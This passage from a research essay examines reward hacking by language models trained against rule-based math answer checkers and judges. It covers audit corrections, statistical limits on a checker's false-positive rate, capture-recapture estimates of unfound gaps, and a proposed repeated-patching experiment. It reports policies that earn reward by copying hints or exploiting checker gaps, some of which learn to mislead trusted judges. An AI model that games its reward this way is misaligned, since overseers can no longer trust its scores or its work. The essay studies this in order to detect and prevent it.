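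To test the correction, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, accuracy was 97.2% when the audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter.

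This was a favorable test for partial auditing because accepted wrong answers made up 30% of the examples used to prepare the model, so the exploit appeared in many audited responses from the start. If a trigger appeared in only one rollout per 100,000, auditing a quarter of accepted responses would catch it about once in 400,000 rollouts. If the exploit then spread to 1% of the 256 rollouts in each step, the audits would catch it roughly every other step, perhaps soon enough to stop it.

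The number of labels needed is a bigger obstacle. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, if the checker accepted half the rollouts, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would take more than 660,000 labels. People could not realistically provide that many, and a judge model might be exploitable too.

### A limit on the false-positive rate

A smaller audit can still put an upper limit on how often the checker accepts wrong answers. Suppose auditors independently sample 500 wrong answers, and the checker rejects them all. If the checker accepts a fraction $r$ of wrong answers, the chance that it rejects all 500 is $(1-r)^{500}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.006. At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.6%.

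A checker that accepts 0.6% of wrong answers could still let a policy learn an exploit. If half the rollouts were wrong, a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each would contain 64,000 wrong answers, and the checker would accept about 380 of them. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with judges, exploits had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time their use rose sharply. If most of the 380 accepted answers used the same trick, the policy might well learn it.

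The limit also depends on the 500 answers being independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, although question difficulty may explain part of it. If false positives were equally correlated, 500 wrong answers drawn in groups of eight would provide only as much information as about 106 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 2.8%.

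Some gaps are also much harder to find than others. Suppose a trick works on every question about the equation of a plane, but only one question in 1,000 is about that. A sample of 500 questions would have a 61% chance of containing none, and the overall false-positive rate would look tiny even though the policy could earn full reward on every one.

Further training also makes the limit outdated, because the 500 answers are evidence only about the policy that wrote them. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot policies, similarly notes that a correction for a grader's errors, calculated for one policy, would need recalculating after retraining.

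### An estimate of the number of unseen gaps

Another approach is to estimate how many gaps remain. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace the use of capture-recapture in software to Harlan Mills's 1972 proposal to plant artificial defects in a program and count how many the testers found. Later researchers used the overlap between the defects that different people found independently. According to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied the method in 1992 to software inspections, in which people read a document or program to look for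 faults.

Suppose one search of a math checker finds 20 gaps and an independent search finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is

$$N = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

The second search found 10 of the 20 gaps from the first, so its 15 gaps are presumably half of a total of about 30. Together the searches found 25 different gaps, which leaves about 5 unseen. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap between the searches. With an overlap of 8 instead of 10, about 10 gaps would remain unseen, and with an overlap of 12, only 2 would.

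The formula assumes that all gaps are equally easy to find. Suppose a checker has 10 obvious gaps, which every search finds, and 100 obscure ones. The first search also finds 10 of the obscure gaps, and the second finds 5 others. The searches again find 20 and 15 gaps with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. But the true total is 110, and 85 gaps have not been found.

Briand and colleagues found the same bias in software inspections. They tested several versions of the method on documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected and that had a known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors between 5% and 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture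 in Software Inspections*, also attribute the low estimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet.

Two searches would therefore be too few, and they might not be independent. If both used language models, the models could easily overlook the same gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Planting gaps in the checker might not solve this. Briand and colleagues note, in discussing Mills's method, that planted defects may be easier to find than real ones.

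Capture-recapture also assumes the population doesn't change between catches. The gaps a policy can reach change as it learns, even if the checker's code stays the same, and a patch can open new ones. *STADS* (2018) applies methods for estimating undiscovered species to automated searches for software bugs. Most of those methods assume the chance of finding each kind of bug doesn't change much during the search. Reinforcement learning violates this assumption because it makes rewarded responses more common.

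How often a policy uses gaps also matters more than how many there are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates this probability by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. Suppose an audit of a policy's outputs finds 40 false positives, 5 of them from gaps seen only once. The chance that the next false positive comes from an unknown gap is then about 5/40, or 12.5%. On average this overestimates the chance, but only while the policy and the checker stay the same. After a patch, the policy may begin to rely on a gap that it had rarely used before.

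### A repeated-patching experiment

To learn whether patching converges, researchers would have to patch a checker and train against it again. A decisive experiment could work like this:

1. Train policies against a widely used checker and record every exploit they learn.
2. Close only those gaps, which produces a new version of the checker.
3. Return to the original starting model and train new policies against the new version.
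4. Repeat until several versions in a row produce no new exploit, then try longer runs and stronger policies.

Each new version of the checker needs fresh training runs because a policy that has already learned a trigger may keep producing it. Researchers could also continue training the old policies, since developers often patch a checker partway through a run, but should report those results separately.

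Several random seeds are necessary because exploits don't appear in every run. An exploit that appears in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of being missed with five seeds and a 3% chance with ten. The policies should differ in strength but come from the same model family, so that differences in habit aren't mistaken for differences in ability.

Every version of the checker should get the same number of rollouts, with the same questions in the same order. If later versions had shorter runs, exploits might disappear only because the policies had fewer chances to find them.

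The hardest part of checking for remaining gaps is getting an independent judgment of which answers are correct. *No Free Checker* describes scoring the rollouts at each checkpoint with both the training grader and a panel of graders that the policy has never trained against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for medical and scientific answers. When a weak judge supplied the reward, the judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger judge, the two sets of scores stayed close.

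According to the panel, even the stronger judge was wrong on 15% to 21% of the points it newly awarded to medical answers. That share didn't grow during training, so it looks more like a steady error rate than a spreading exploit. The proposed experiment would also need to distinguish between the two.

A panel of language models could also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that trained against reasoning judges and learned to write outputs that misled the more trusted judge as well. For math answers, researchers could often use a program instead of judges. A program can compute a sum exactly, or test an equation of a plane at points on and off the plane. The oracle should check each rollout separately, because false negatives can offset false positives in an average, as they could in the earlier comparison with GPT-4o.

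For each exploit, the log should include the trigger, the questions it works on, its first appearance, its onset and the number of rewards it had earned by then. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the checker's version, its extraction settings, and its error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

The results could favor any of the three views of patching:

| Result | View it favors |
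|---|---|
| New exploits fall to zero, and longer runs and stronger policies find no more | Patching converges |
| Policies exploit every new version, perhaps later each time | Patching only delays exploitation |
| With the same checker, exploits appear or disappear when the policy or the questions change | The outcome depends on which gaps a policy can reach |

The last result requires another test, in which researchers keep the checker fixed and either add a new type of question or fine-tune a policy on a few examples of an exploit.

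Even if ten training runs produced no exploit, the chance of one in the next run could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without an exploit would lower that limit to about 10%.

An experiment covering every combination of five versions, three policies and ten seeds would take 150 runs. At 128,000 rollouts per run, it would need 19.2 million rollouts, less than four times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. But the exploit of the judge behind Math-Verify began only after about 3.7 million rollouts. If every run were that long, the experiment would need about 555 million rollouts.

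### How close published studies come

No known study has done this with a rule-based math answer checker. Several have parts of the design:

| Study | Successive patches | New training runs | How it detected exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One | Yes, with ten seeds on MATH | Approximate comparison with reference answers |
| *Gaia2* | One | Yes | Method not reported |
| Lyu and colleagues | One rule added in each of four runs | Yes, with triggers seeded in advance | Counts of known patterns |
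| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | None | Yes | Exact oracle on every rollout |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* | Several | No, attackers followed prompts | Judge |

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* has the best oracle, but each of its seven graders has a fault at a different stage of the reward calculation. Because they are not successive repairs of the same grader, the results can't show whether repeated fixes would eventually close every exploit.

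*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* comes closest to testing repeated patching, because its attacker tries again after each repair. But the process may end once the attacker fails within a fixed number of attempts, so gaps could remain. Rajan likewise treats every exploit count in the coding audit as a lower bound, given the attacker and tests used.

A practical first experiment could reuse the decimal sums that Egashira and colleagues used, with exact arithmetic to determine which answers are correct. Researchers could use Math-Verify as published instead of planting errors. But this would test only how the checker handles numbers. Many of the known gaps involve lists, intervals and equations, so a full experiment would also need questions with those kinds of answers.
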